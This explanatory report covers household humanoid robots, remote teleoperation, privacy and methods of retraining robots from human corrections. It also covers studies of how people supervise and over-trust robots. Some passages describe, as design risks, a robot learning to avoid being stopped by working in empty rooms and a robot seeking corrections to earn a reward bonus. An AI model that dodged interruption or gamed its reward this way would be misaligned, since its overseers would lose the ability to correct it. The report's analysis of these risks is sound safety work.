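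Owners can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom, though SMARTmania notes that NEO then won't clean that bathroom on its own either. NEO's maker also promises to blur people in the operator's view. This protects faces but not the letters on the table, and it removes information the operator may need, such as whether a toddler is reaching for the robot's hand. It also depends on software that finds every person in every image. At 30 images a second, software that missed a person in one image in a thousand would show somebody unblurred about twice a minute.

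The sessions also give 1X recordings for training. The company writes in its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, that it neither sells the data nor builds profiles of users from it, and that owners "can always opt out". But 1X's first buyers must reportedly agree to let employees see into their homes through the robot's cameras and control it. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, explained why: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." The two accounts may be compatible if owners can refuse to have their data used for training but can't refuse the operators. Before buying, a customer could ask 1X whether owners can book a session and keep the recording out of training.

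None of this binds the company yet. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the product information on its website as a "general illustration" and not a warranty. Customers who pre-order also consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers website visits, payments and cookies but does not mention the robot's cameras or Expert sessions. Customers see the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to buy. They then have 14 days to cancel for a full refund of the deposit, and can use that time to check whether the terms include the promises about consent, blurring and opting out.

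1X expects to need fewer experts over time. In January 2026 it introduced a model meant to handle tasks that had required an expert. According to SMARTmania, the model generates a short video of how the task should look and turns it into movements, taking 12 seconds of computing for 5 seconds of motion.

### What people have seen operators do in homes

No NEO is publicly known to be in a customer's home, so nobody outside the company can yet say how the blurring or the consent step works in practice. The best evidence about remote operation in strangers' homes comes from Tau.

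A reporter for MIT Technology Review booked Tau without at first saying they were a journalist. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, blamed heat, which had shut down the remote controller's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot still left taps dripping and knocked things over. It isn't clear whether a person or the software was in control at those moments. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then.

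The stalls show that a robot with a remote operator can also fail because of problems with the operator's headset, computer or air conditioning. Stalling was at least the safe response. If something goes wrong, Tau's technicians can also put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor, according to CBS News. They are also supposed to keep people and robots from getting too close to each other, but the robot's two cameras are in its head, so the technician may not see a child who comes up behind it.

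Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, and its robots don't handle medication or cash, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. These are sensible limits on what a stranger may do through a robot, but the customer has to stay home for an hour to have the floor mopped.

### A remote expert against a voice agent

A resident who knows what they want but can't steer a robot needs a person or program to instruct it for them. Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026), in *Pack It My Way*, compared a remote human expert in this role with a voice agent, a program that turns speech into commands for the robot. Twelve people from a university, aged 19 to 40, played the resident. A robot arm put a block into a container that already held two others, and the participant then corrected where it went.

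With the expert, the participant raised an open palm and the arm stopped. The expert, who had more than 200 hours of practice, then took control, watching by webcam and steering with a handheld controller. The participant kept talking until the block was in the right place. With the voice agent, the participant gave one spoken instruction from a card of accepted phrases, such as "3 cm from the fragile object". The agent ran on a local computer and matched keywords to placements by fixed rules, without a language model.

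Both routes stored the correction as a direction and distance from another block. The researchers then moved the other two blocks, and the arm used the stored correction to place its block again without help.

| Task | What the participant specified | Expert and voice agent compared, right after the correction | Change in score once the other blocks had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Where a "soft" block should go to shield a "fragile" one from a "heavy" one | Equivalence not shown | No significant change with either |
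| Compactness | How tightly to pack the block | Equivalent | Higher with both |
| Grouping | Which block it belonged with | Equivalent | Lower with the voice agent, no significant change with the expert |

"Equivalent" here means the average scores differed by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants used fewer words with the voice agent, and the difference was significant for protection and grouping. Longer instructions were not associated with better placements. Eight of the 12 participants found both equally easy to use. Five thought the human was more reliable, three thought the voice agent was, and four saw no difference.

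The drop in grouping has a plain cause. Suppose the agent stores "group it with Object 2" as 5 centimetres to the right of Object 2. If somebody then moves Object 1 to that side, the block ends up next to both. The researchers' grouping score is

1 − distance to the related block / (distance to the related block + distance to the unrelated one)

so if the unrelated block was 15 centimetres away before and is 5 centimetres away now, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. A program that stored the reason, that the two belong together, could pick a new spot.

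The scores also measure residents' wishes less well than the word "equivalent" suggests. Participants could ask for loose packing, but the compactness score is higher when the triangle between the three blocks is smaller, so a robot that packed loosely as asked could score badly. Three blocks in a straight line score a perfect 1 however far apart they are. The blocks all had the same shape and weight, so the expert had little chance to use their main advantage, skill with awkward objects.

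The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a simple program can pass on simple wishes about where things go, but it provides little evidence about who should handle tasks such as folding a fitted sheet. Kotapati and colleagues suggest keeping human experts for ambiguous or higher-stakes requests, and the results on protection offer some support for this.

### What the operator can't know or feel

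A remote operator recognises a closed laptop that the robot's software misidentifies as a grey tray, but doesn't know that the tablecloth was a grandmother's or that the man asking for the spare keys moved out last month. In the packing study, someone in the room told the expert what they wanted, whereas an operator working while the owner is out has only the task list.

Privacy rules can make this gap wider. New Atlas reports that Weave promises its operators' corrections involve no audio. That is welcome in a living room, but it presumably means that a resident can't tell the operator "not that shirt". The added privacy is worth that limit when the robot is folding laundry, but it wouldn't be if the robot were clearing a dinner table.

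If the video sent to a remote operator and the returning command together take a quarter of a second, a robot's hand moving at half a metre a second travels about 12 centimetres further before the operator's reaction has any effect. The operator may also not feel a push on the robot's arm. So a resident's stop, by voice, hand or button, should act on the robot directly and override whatever the operator is doing.

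### Who else could be looking

Promises and contracts have failed to keep images from household robots private. In 2020 the robot vacuum maker iRobot had test versions of a Roomba photograph volunteers' homes to train its AI. As SMARTmania recounts, contract workers in Venezuela who labelled the pictures shared some in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The volunteers had agreed to the data collection, and both companies involved called the sharing a breach of contract. Blurring the images on the robot before they left the house would have protected the woman better than either contract did.

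Someone who broke into the operators' system could move the robot as well as see through its cameras. 1X says NEO can move its hands at up to 8 metres a second and lift up to 154 pounds (70 kilograms). During remote sessions, the safety circuit could enforce a much lower speed limit that no remote command can raise. Opening a session could require somebody to press a button on the robot's body, which a remote hacker can't do. The light should be wired to switch on with the connection, so that no software can keep it off.

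The owner may also steer the robot remotely, for example to check the stove from the office. This is dangerous if the owner is a controlling partner, or a former partner who still has the password. Published descriptions mention the light only in connection with 1X's operators, but it should come on for anybody who connects. Whoever is at home should be able to end the session, even if their name isn't on the account.

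## Retraining the robot from corrections

When a remote operator steers a wet mug away from a laptop and to a rack, the robot can record what its cameras saw and how the operator moved its arm. Retraining on such recordings can lead the robot to use the rack by itself next time. Retraining can also teach the robot something false, and the maker can send the resulting update to thousands of homes at once.

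### Why good demonstrations are not enough

Makers usually train a policy to copy recordings of people doing the task well by remote control. An expert who puts mugs on a rack never lets the robot's hand drift towards a laptop, so no recording shows how to get back from there. The trained policy makes small errors, and sooner or later one of them takes the hand somewhere that appears in no recording. The next movement is then little better than a guess and may take the hand further off course.

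*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert met can make as many as T² × ε mistakes in a task of T steps, because one error can lead to others. Figure's dishwasher run had 61 actions. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a robot would make about 0.06 mistakes per run of that length if errors never led to further errors, and about 3.7 (61² × 0.001) in the worst case.

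Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The unfinished policy controls the machine, the software records the situations it gets into, and an expert supplies the right action for each, so the training data include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. Expected mistakes now grow in proportion to T, provided that a mistake can be repaired within a few steps. That condition holds for a mug set down crooked but not for one dropped on the floor, and for mistakes like the second the guarantee may be no better than for plain copying. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee rests on theoretical assumptions and does not ensure good results from limited data.

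DAgger is awkward when the expert is a person, who has to show how they would move the arm while the arm does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this is less safe because the expert is not fully in control. It probably also makes the person's corrections worse, because the machine seems to respond late. In HG-DAgger (short for "human-gated" DAgger), the person decides when to take over and then has full control. It did better than both DAgger and plain copying on simulated and real driving tasks.

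### The training loop

For a household robot, the human-gated loop runs as follows.

1. Train a policy on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot do the task while a person watches.
3. When the robot goes wrong, the person takes over, steers until the problem is solved, and hands control back.
4. Add the recording of the takeover to all the earlier data.
5. Retrain the policy on the whole collection, not only on the new recordings.
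6. Compare the new policy with the earlier ones, keep whichever does best, and return to step 2.

The last step is easy to skip, but it was already in DAgger, which ends by returning the policy that does best in validation.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes retraining robots on takeovers pooled from several machines. Two-armed AgiBot G2 robots learned to arrange flowers, fold a T-shirt, plug in a charger, assemble a stool and pack a phone into its box. They succeeded in an average of 36.3% of attempts after training on demonstrations, and 81.0% after training on the pooled takeovers. The researchers ran 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied none of the data, so the gain was not limited to the robots that people had corrected.

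When the policy learned from only one robot's corrections, its success on the three hardest tasks could fall below where it started. The researchers suspect that it adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A household robot that learned only from its own home would face the same risk.

### What to keep from a takeover

Suppose the robot moves a mug towards a laptop for three seconds, and the operator then takes over and spends five seconds putting it on the rack. The designer has to decide what the robot should learn from each of those periods.

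| Rule | The robot's three seconds | The person's five seconds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the person | Ignore them | Copy them | The robot copies clumsy corrections too |
| Copy everything, with labels | Keep them, labelled by how well they went | Keep them, labelled as good | Some labels are wrong |
| Penalise the takeover | Lower the score of the last moments | Treat them as ordinary experience | The robot learns to avoid takeovers by other means than doing better |
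| Reward the person's movements | Treat them as ordinary experience | Raise their score a little | The robot learns to get into trouble |

HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the person's movements. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a vision-language-action model for tabletop work, uses a stricter version at one stage of training and copies them only from runs that ended in success. This excludes corrections that failed to save the run, but a run in which the mug reached the rack after dripping on the laptop may still count as a success.

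*RLIF* (2023) uses reinforcement learning and penalizes the robot when a person intervenes. Because the score comes from the person's decision to step in, the method needs neither an expert corrector nor a separate measure of success. This suits a resident who can stop the robot but can't steer it. The drawback, as with pushes, is that people often don't step in until seconds after the error. *WCM* (2026) places the penalty more precisely in its real-robot training, with a large penalty at the point of failure in runs that a person then rescued.

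The timing of a takeover also affects how useful the person's movements are as training data. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies it as a key factor in how much a policy improves. An operator who steps in late mostly records a rescue from a situation the robot should never have reached. Such rescues are still somewhat useful, because corrections that return the robot to a familiar position and then finish the task teach it to retry (*Pixel-UMI*, 2026).

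### RECAP and its 2026 successors

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) presents RECAP, a method that trains a VLA on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's corrections together. A second network looks at the camera images and predicts how many steps remain until the task is done, with a very low score if it expects failure. The software then checks how each stretch of movement changed the forecast:

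advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected afterwards

Suppose the forecast is 20 more steps when the robot lifts the mug. If the forecast is 12 five steps later, the advantage is 20 − 5 − 12 = 3, so the movement went better than expected. If the hand has instead swung towards the laptop and the forecast has risen to 40, the advantage is 20 − 5 − 40 = −25. A text label marks each movement as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and as bad otherwise. The VLA trains on all the movements with their labels. When the robot is working, the VLA always receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

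The company tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. Each round of training on boxes used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an expert could step in. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except a laundry test with a button-up shirt, and the failure rate fell by about half. A household robot that loaded the dishwasher once a day would take more than two and a half years to make 960 attempts, so this kind of training needs a fleet of robots or a laboratory.

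In one test, the robot improved without corrections. It had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. *π*0.6* argues that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found. They do little for finer points such as speed, because a person taking over disrupts the task and even experts don't correct consistently.

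In 2026 the company added a much faster training method for the hardest few seconds of a task. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) freeze the VLA and train two small networks on a compressed summary of what it computes. One adjusts the VLA's movements, and the other scores the result. Success at driving a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), learning to plug in a network cable took 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours with resets and other overhead. Half the final attempts were faster than any human demonstration. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure, but corrections were optional. The method might help a robot learn to open a stubborn cupboard latch in a particular home, though nobody has reported trying that.

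The 96-robot study compared both methods, starting from the policies that averaged 81.0%. One round of RECAP raised the average to about 86%, and the *RL Token* method, training on a single robot, raised it to about 85%. The researchers' own method reached 97.3% without further corrections. It takes the last few seconds before a failure, searches successful runs for similar moments, and trains more heavily on those. The comparison favours the researchers' method because it used up to 96 robots and many more attempts. Still, the results suggest that corrections matter most early on, and that a large fleet can then improve mainly from knowing which attempts succeeded. In the study, paid operators reported which attempts succeeded and reset the scene after each one, but a home has nobody in that role.

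Retraining of this kind is also spreading beyond the laboratories that invented it. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a beta service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots.

### How good people's corrections are

RECAP labels every movement a person makes during a takeover as good. *π*0.6* calls this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing about 2,000 runs. To judge both the people and the robot, the researchers trained a separate policy to do each task very well and a network to estimate how quickly any movement would lead to success.

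The person's movement was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from its goal than before. The researchers estimated that movements during takeovers led to a path 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for planned demonstrations. People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and much less in response to a single bad movement.

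These numbers probably understate how good people's corrections are, because the measure counts only speed towards the goal, so a careful detour around a laptop would score as a poor correction. The controls also didn't let people rotate the robot's hand. But the numbers overstate how well residents would do, since most have never steered a robot arm. It is safer to treat a resident's correction as a useful hint than as the right answer.

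The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, does this by adding a small bonus to the robot's score for each movement the person makes. Suppose putting the mug on the rack is worth 1, each corrected movement earns 0.1, and a rescue takes 20 movements. If the software simply added these up, a run with a rescue would score 3 and a run without one would score 1, so the robot would learn to head for the laptop to get corrected. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choice of movements in the situation where the person stepped in. The other counts only the task, and the software uses it to judge everything that led up to that situation.

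A real two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials. When trained with a method that combined copying the corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning, it never succeeded. At pouring coffee beans, the success rates were 70% for Q-OIL and 30% for the other method, from only ten trials each, and people had to control the robot for less than half as much of the training time with Q-OIL. In simulation, simply copying the corrections worked about as well as Q-OIL when they came from a perfect expert. How sophisticated a method a maker needs therefore depends on who corrects the robot.

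*BEE* (2026) uses agreement between corrections as another sign of their quality. A model predicts how a person would correct each movement and how consistent those corrections would be. The policy stays close to the person's corrections where they agree and has more freedom where they vary. This filters out random clumsiness, but not a bad habit that a person repeats every time.

### Reusing one correction in new situations

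A policy that copies corrections may learn only what to do in the exact scene where they happened. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to store the reason for each correction instead. The person takes over and explains the problem, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model, which handles images and text, then writes a short program with two main parts. One describes when the correction applies, such as when the mug is near the plate. The other scores how badly a movement violates it, such as how far the mug tilts.

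The software tests this program against the recording, and the model revises it if the score isn't worse just before the takeover than during it. When the robot is working, the unchanged VLA proposes several movements, a simple physical model predicts where each would take the objects, and the robot carries out the one that breaks the rule least.

With three to six corrections per task on a real arm, the robot completed 61.0% of the steps of its tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it succeeded in 84% of trials after eight corrections, compared with 28% for copying the corrections. In another test, the program from a single correction kept the arm away from a coffee machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. The simulated results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the simulator itself predicted where each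 movement would lead.

Bahety and colleagues hope that corrections will also carry over to related tasks, but their reported tests changed only the scene and the position of objects. It is unclear whether a rule about mugs would help with wine glasses. The method can't express corrections about force, such as "don't squeeze so hard", and it fails if none of the VLA's proposals is good. Needless takeovers are also a problem because the threshold for applying a rule is set at the mildest violation recorded just before any takeover. One nervous resident could therefore make the robot apply the rule far too often.

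A household resident can read the list of rules, each with the sentence that prompted it, and delete any of them, which nobody can do with the internal settings of a neural network. The researchers don't stress this advantage.

### Four things retraining can get wrong

Retraining can make a robot lose old skills, because a network stores all its skills in the same settings and changing them to improve one task can damage another. In the study of safe stopping by Liu, Wang and colleagues, one way of training a robot not to do a single task left it unable to do any of the others. RECAP, Q-OIL and the 96-robot study all measured success at the tasks they were training, which would not reveal damage to other tasks. Training on the old and new data together limits the loss, as does freezing the main model, which *RL Token* and OOPSIERECOVER do. RECAP starts each round of training from the original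 pretrained model because its developers found this helped avoid gradual drift.

One household's habits can also spread to others. Suppose 600 of 1,000 homes put wet mugs on a rack and 400 put them in the sink, and the maker trains one policy on all their corrections. If the policy chooses at random in those proportions, it will put 48% of mugs in the wrong place (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). If it always chooses the rack, it will be wrong every time in the 400 homes that use the sink. One home can skew the data further by sending many more corrections than the others. If it sends 5,000 and 100 other homes send ten each, it supplies 83% of the data. The maker should cap each home's contribution and use the pooled data to train skills, such as gripping a wet handle. Preferences, such as where mugs go, should be stored in a memory that stays with the household and that the planner uses.

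A wrong correction can become permanent. It may come from a child, from somebody who mistook a correct movement for an error, or from an operator who didn't know the house rules. Since RECAP counts all corrections as good, a maker that used it with residents would need to screen their corrections first. For skills, it helps to compare each correction with the outcome of the run. For preferences, the robot could ask "Should I always do that?" before storing one.

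Finally, the software can read silence as approval. Bıyık describes a method called MILE that learns from the moments when a person could have stepped in and didn't. It estimates

chance of stepping in = Φ(value of the person's own action − value of what they expect the robot to do − cost of stepping in)

where Φ turns a number into a probability (0 gives 50%, 2 gives 98% and −1 gives 16%). Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that its current movement is a mistake. A mistake would be 3 worse than what the person would do, and a correct movement would be just as good. For someone standing next to the robot, stepping in costs 1. If that person does nothing, the chance of a mistake drops from 20% to 0.7%. For someone on the phone, stepping in costs 4, and their silence only lowers the chance to 17%.

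The formula is sound, but the cost is hard to know. Software that assumed a cost of 1 for everybody would treat the silence of the person on the phone as near proof that nothing was wrong. Bıyık limits the inference to people who are present and able to intervene. Even then, the formula depends on what the person expects the robot to do, so somebody who wrongly believes the arm is about to swerve will also say nothing. A robot should learn from silence only if it has good evidence that someone was watching, because people may say nothing about a large share of its failures.

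### How a robot can learn to avoid being stopped

A robot that loses points whenever somebody stops it can avoid the loss by making fewer mistakes or by working where nobody will stop it. Suppose clearing the kitchen table earns 10 points and clearing the dining table earns 7. The resident is usually in the kitchen and stops the robot there half the time, often just to get past it. If a stopped job earns 0, the kitchen table earns 5 on average. A robot that learns from average results will go to the dining room, although the resident wanted the kitchen done.

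In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked out, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which learning rules escape this. They asked when a robot that people sometimes override will end up with the behaviour it would have learned if nobody had. Two classic rules differ in how they value a step:

Q-learning: value of a step = reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: value of a step = reward + value of the next action actually carried out

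When the resident makes the robot hold still in the kitchen, its next action is worth 0. Sarsa includes that 0 in its average and values the kitchen at 5. Q-learning uses the best available action, carrying on, and values the kitchen at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

The proof describes what the robot eventually learns from unlimited experience in which it keeps trying every option, not how it behaves in its first year in a home. It also covers only stops that override the robot's action without changing its reward. If the software subtracts 8 points for each stop, Q-learning values the kitchen at 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 and also chooses the dining room. Recording a stop as a failed job has a similar effect. Current methods for VLAs may not use either kind of rule. RECAP's forecasts are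 based on how past runs turned out, so if the maker logged residents' stops as failures, RECAP could forecast worse outcomes when a person is standing nearby.

Safe interruptibility also conflicts with *RLIF*, because a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped, while *RLIF* uses the stop as a training signal. A workable compromise is for the robot to learn from what the person did after taking over, and from a separate judgement of whether the job went well, without scoring the stop itself. Neither the ordinary stop nor the emergency stop should ever carry a penalty. If a maker does use penalties, it should check whether the robot has started to favour empty rooms or to work faster when people are near.

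### When to test an update and when to undo it

Updates often make robots worse. In the 96-robot study, training with corrections from one robot reduced performance, and so did the researchers' own method on two tasks when only eight robots supplied the data. In RECAP's tests, the number of boxes assembled per hour fell after one round of training, then rose. Makers should therefore treat any change to a shared policy as unsafe until they have tested the new version against the old one on the corrected task and a fixed set of other chores. They should test the robot's response to stops separately, and a single new failure on that test should block the release.

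Small drops in success rate are hard to detect. When the 96-robot study applied RECAP to phone packaging, success went from 79.2% to 75.0%, a difference of five trials out of 120 that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, a maker needs roughly 700 trials of each version. That is too many for a single home but feasible with a test fleet or a good simulator. The maker can then send the update to a few homes before the rest.

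Not every change needs a release test. An instruction like "Wet mugs go on the rack" is stored as a line in the household's memory, so it can take effect at once if the robot repeats it aloud and a resident can delete it. The small networks in *RL Token* are a harder case because they update hundreds of times a second, which leaves no time for a release test. Physical Intelligence suggests that such learning could run during normal use. The method keeps the adjusted movements close to the VLA's own, and the VLA stays frozen, so a robot could undo the learned changes by switching the small networks off. In a home, it would be sensible to allow this learning only for tasks that can't hurt anyone, with limits on speed and force that it can't change.

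The previous version should stay on the robot so it can be restored without an internet connection. Any injury, missed stop, or clear rise in broken objects should trigger an automatic return to that version. A rise in takeovers is a weaker reason to return to it. Takeovers may also fall because residents have given up correcting the robot, so a fall doesn't prove that the robot has improved.

After restoring the old policy, the maker also has to find and delete the bad corrections from the training data, or the next round of retraining will bring the mistake back. The maker can find them only if each recording is labelled with who gave the correction, in which home and when.

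## Whether people give the corrections a robot needs

A robot can learn from corrections only if a resident notices a mistake and responds to it. If nobody responds when a robot puts a wet mug on a laptop, the robot has no stop, instruction or recording to learn from, and some training methods treat the lack of a response as approval. Roboticists have usually assumed that people step in when a robot is about to fail and otherwise leave it alone, but very few have tested this assumption.

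### Sixty people watching a robot sort shapes

The most direct check is a Yale University study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people each supervised a robot arm whose task was to put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. In a planned failure, it either headed for a hole of the wrong colour or missed the holes. Participants could grab the arm at any moment and guide it to the right place. They believed that the arm was learning from them and that each success would earn them extra money, but the arm followed a script and everyone received the full bonus.

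The paper reports that supervisors let some failures pass uncorrected and changed some movements that would have succeeded.

| | Weaker robot (25% success) | Stronger robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust the stronger robot too much and miss its failures, and to distrust the weaker one and interrupt it for no reason. They explain the reversal by saying that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor robot the "benefit of the doubt" until it is clearly about to fail.

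The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the arm took short, direct paths, people corrected the stronger robot with an average of 14% of its path left, and the weaker one with less than 5% left. The researchers also tried exaggerated movements that revealed early which hole the arm was heading for, but these did not make people significantly better at telling failures from successes.

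The rate of unnecessary corrections averaged 9.8% but varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A few participants probably interrupted the stronger robot very often, while most rarely did. Training data from a household with someone who interrupts that often would be very misleading.

### What silence is worth

If software treats an uncorrected action as approved, the number that matters is the share of uncorrected actions that were really failures:

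share = f × m / (f × m + (1 − f) × (1 − u))

The weaker robot fails 75% of the time without help. People miss 11.3% of its failures and correct 2% of its successes, so missed failures make up 8.5% of all attempts (0.75 × 0.113) and uncorrected successes make up 24.5% (0.25 × 0.98). So about 26% of uncorrected attempts are failures (0.085 / 0.33). For the stronger robot, the share is about 1%.

The preprint of the study gives very different figures, 4.1% for the weaker robot and 7.1% for the stronger. These figures do not follow from the preprint's own definitions. Averaging over people instead of trials could change the results a little, but not from 26% to 4%.

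The most likely explanation is that the preprint swapped the labels "weaker" and "stronger", both for missed corrections and for this share. Readers can check this using the number of corrections the preprint reports for each robot.

| | Calculated from the rates as printed | Calculated with the two missed-correction rates swapped | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections of the weaker robot | 1,287 | 1,409 | 1,411 |
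| Corrections of the stronger robot | 608 | 567 | 539 |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, weaker robot | 26% | 8% | 4.1% (7.1% if mislabelled) |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, stronger robot | 1% | 4% | 7.1% (4.1% if mislabelled) |

The standard deviation also supports this. In a second analysis that leaves out the first 32 trials, the preprint reports a missed-correction rate of 0.8% for the stronger robot, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Each person supervising that robot had about eight failures left to miss, so one miss would count as 12.5%. With an average of 0.8%, the standard deviation could not be much below 3 points. The weaker robot had about 24 failures left per person, and its reported figures are consistent with that number.

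If the labels are swapped, people missed 11.3% of the stronger robot's failures and 2.8% of the weaker one's, which fits the researchers' original prediction. The finding about unnecessary corrections still holds, because swapping those rates too would make the totals fit worse. In their later paper on correction timing, Wang and colleagues repeat that people sometimes correct a competent robot unnecessarily, but do not mention the result on missed corrections. The claim that people let a poor robot's mistakes pass more often is too uncertain to build on until the researchers confirm the labels.

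Under either reading, silence is weaker evidence of success when the robot is bad at its job (26% against 1%, or 8% against 4%). The paper instead advises that software should give less weight to silence when the robot is highly competent, but that advice rests on the printed 7.1% and 4.1% and is probably wrong.

These rates are also close to the highest we could expect in a home. The participants had practised, stood next to the arm and had nothing else to do for an hour. They thought their pay depended on the result, and they could tell the right answer from the colours. They came from a university community and were 27 years old on average. A resident has to judge harder questions, such as whether a bowl belongs in a particular cupboard, usually while doing something else.

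Figure's Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of attempts in strangers' homes. If a resident watches a robot with that failure rate all the time, misses 10% of its failures and corrects 5% of its successes, about 8% of the uncorrected attempts are failures. If the resident watches only half the time, the share rises to 31%. If nobody watches, it is 44%, and the lack of a correction gives no information about whether an attempt succeeded. An uncorrected attempt looks the same in the robot's log in all three cases unless the log also records whether anyone was watching.

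### Corrections at the last moment

A correction can also come too late to help. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) reports that only 876 of the 3,585 corrections in the Yale group's larger set of recordings came in the first 90% of the arm's planned movement. About three in four came in the last tenth, which lasted roughly a second and a half.

Waiting is sensible when a robot sorts blocks, because the person can be sure of the mistake by then and a block held over the wrong hole has done no harm. If the robot is moving a wet mug one metre, a person who waits until the last tenth of the movement has only 10 centimetres in which to stop it. At half a metre a second, the hand travels more than half a metre before even the fastest stop described earlier halts it. People who have learned on harmless chores that they can wait will probably wait on riskier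 ones too.

Wang also tried to forecast when a person would step in. One model assumed that the person's opinion of the movement falls steadily until they act. It predicted the moment of correction to within about a second on average, and worked about as well for people whose data it had not trained on. A household robot might use such a forecast to slow down as a correction becomes likely. But the test included only movements that people did correct, so it doesn't show whether the model could recognize a mistake that the person would let pass.

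The effort people put into a correction is a poor guide to its quality. In the first Yale study, the correlation between how hard people pushed and how accurately they placed the shape ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations this weak give very little support to software that treats a hard push as a careful one, though the researchers read them as support for the common assumption that people trade effort against precision.

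### Mistakes that look like successes

People sometimes don't correct a robot because they see nothing wrong. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

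| What the arm did in the first video | Average change in the next score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle and pushed it instead | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds above the bottle | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

In the thermos video, the bottle was still on the table at the end, yet 42% of viewers answered that the robot had successfully moved it to the bin. They had read a description of the task, seen a photograph of the table and bet money on the outcome. The group was small (26 people), and some may have accepted another drinks container in place of the bottle. Still, a resident glancing up from a phone would probably be no better at noticing the failure.

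This pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on people's corrections. People lose the most confidence in a robot when it fails clumsily, but the robot can often detect those failures itself, for example when a bottle has not moved. It most needs a person to catch mistakes it makes smoothly, such as handling the wrong object or setting a mug down neatly on a laptop.

The evidence that the failures differ is only moderate. It narrowly missed the researchers' threshold once they allowed for running several tests, and Violette and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which clumsy errors and wrong choices damaged trust equally. Violette and colleagues' participants also watched recordings and could not intervene.

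Confidence came back quickly. After two more videos in which the arm succeeded, 95% of participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence, regardless of what they had seen first. People who had watched an outright failure remained slightly less sure than the rest. People may therefore stop watching a household robot after it has worked well for a while.

### Going along with a faulty robot

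People may also notice that a robot is unreliable and still do what it asks. In a 2015 experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had people spend time with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then made unusual requests, such as throwing away someone else's unopened letters. Participants who met the faulty robot thought less of it, but its faults made little difference to whether they complied. It mattered more whether the effects of a request could be undone.

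*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed towards an exit. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly, although they could have left by the door they had come in through.

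This has not held in every setting. In the same group's earlier tests in virtual buildings, people could lose much of their trust in a robot after a single mistake. One difference is that a person at a screen can think calmly about the robot's record, while someone in a smoky corridor has a few seconds to decide whether to follow a robot that appears to know the way. Participants in a university building may also have reasonably assumed that the researchers would not let them be harmed.

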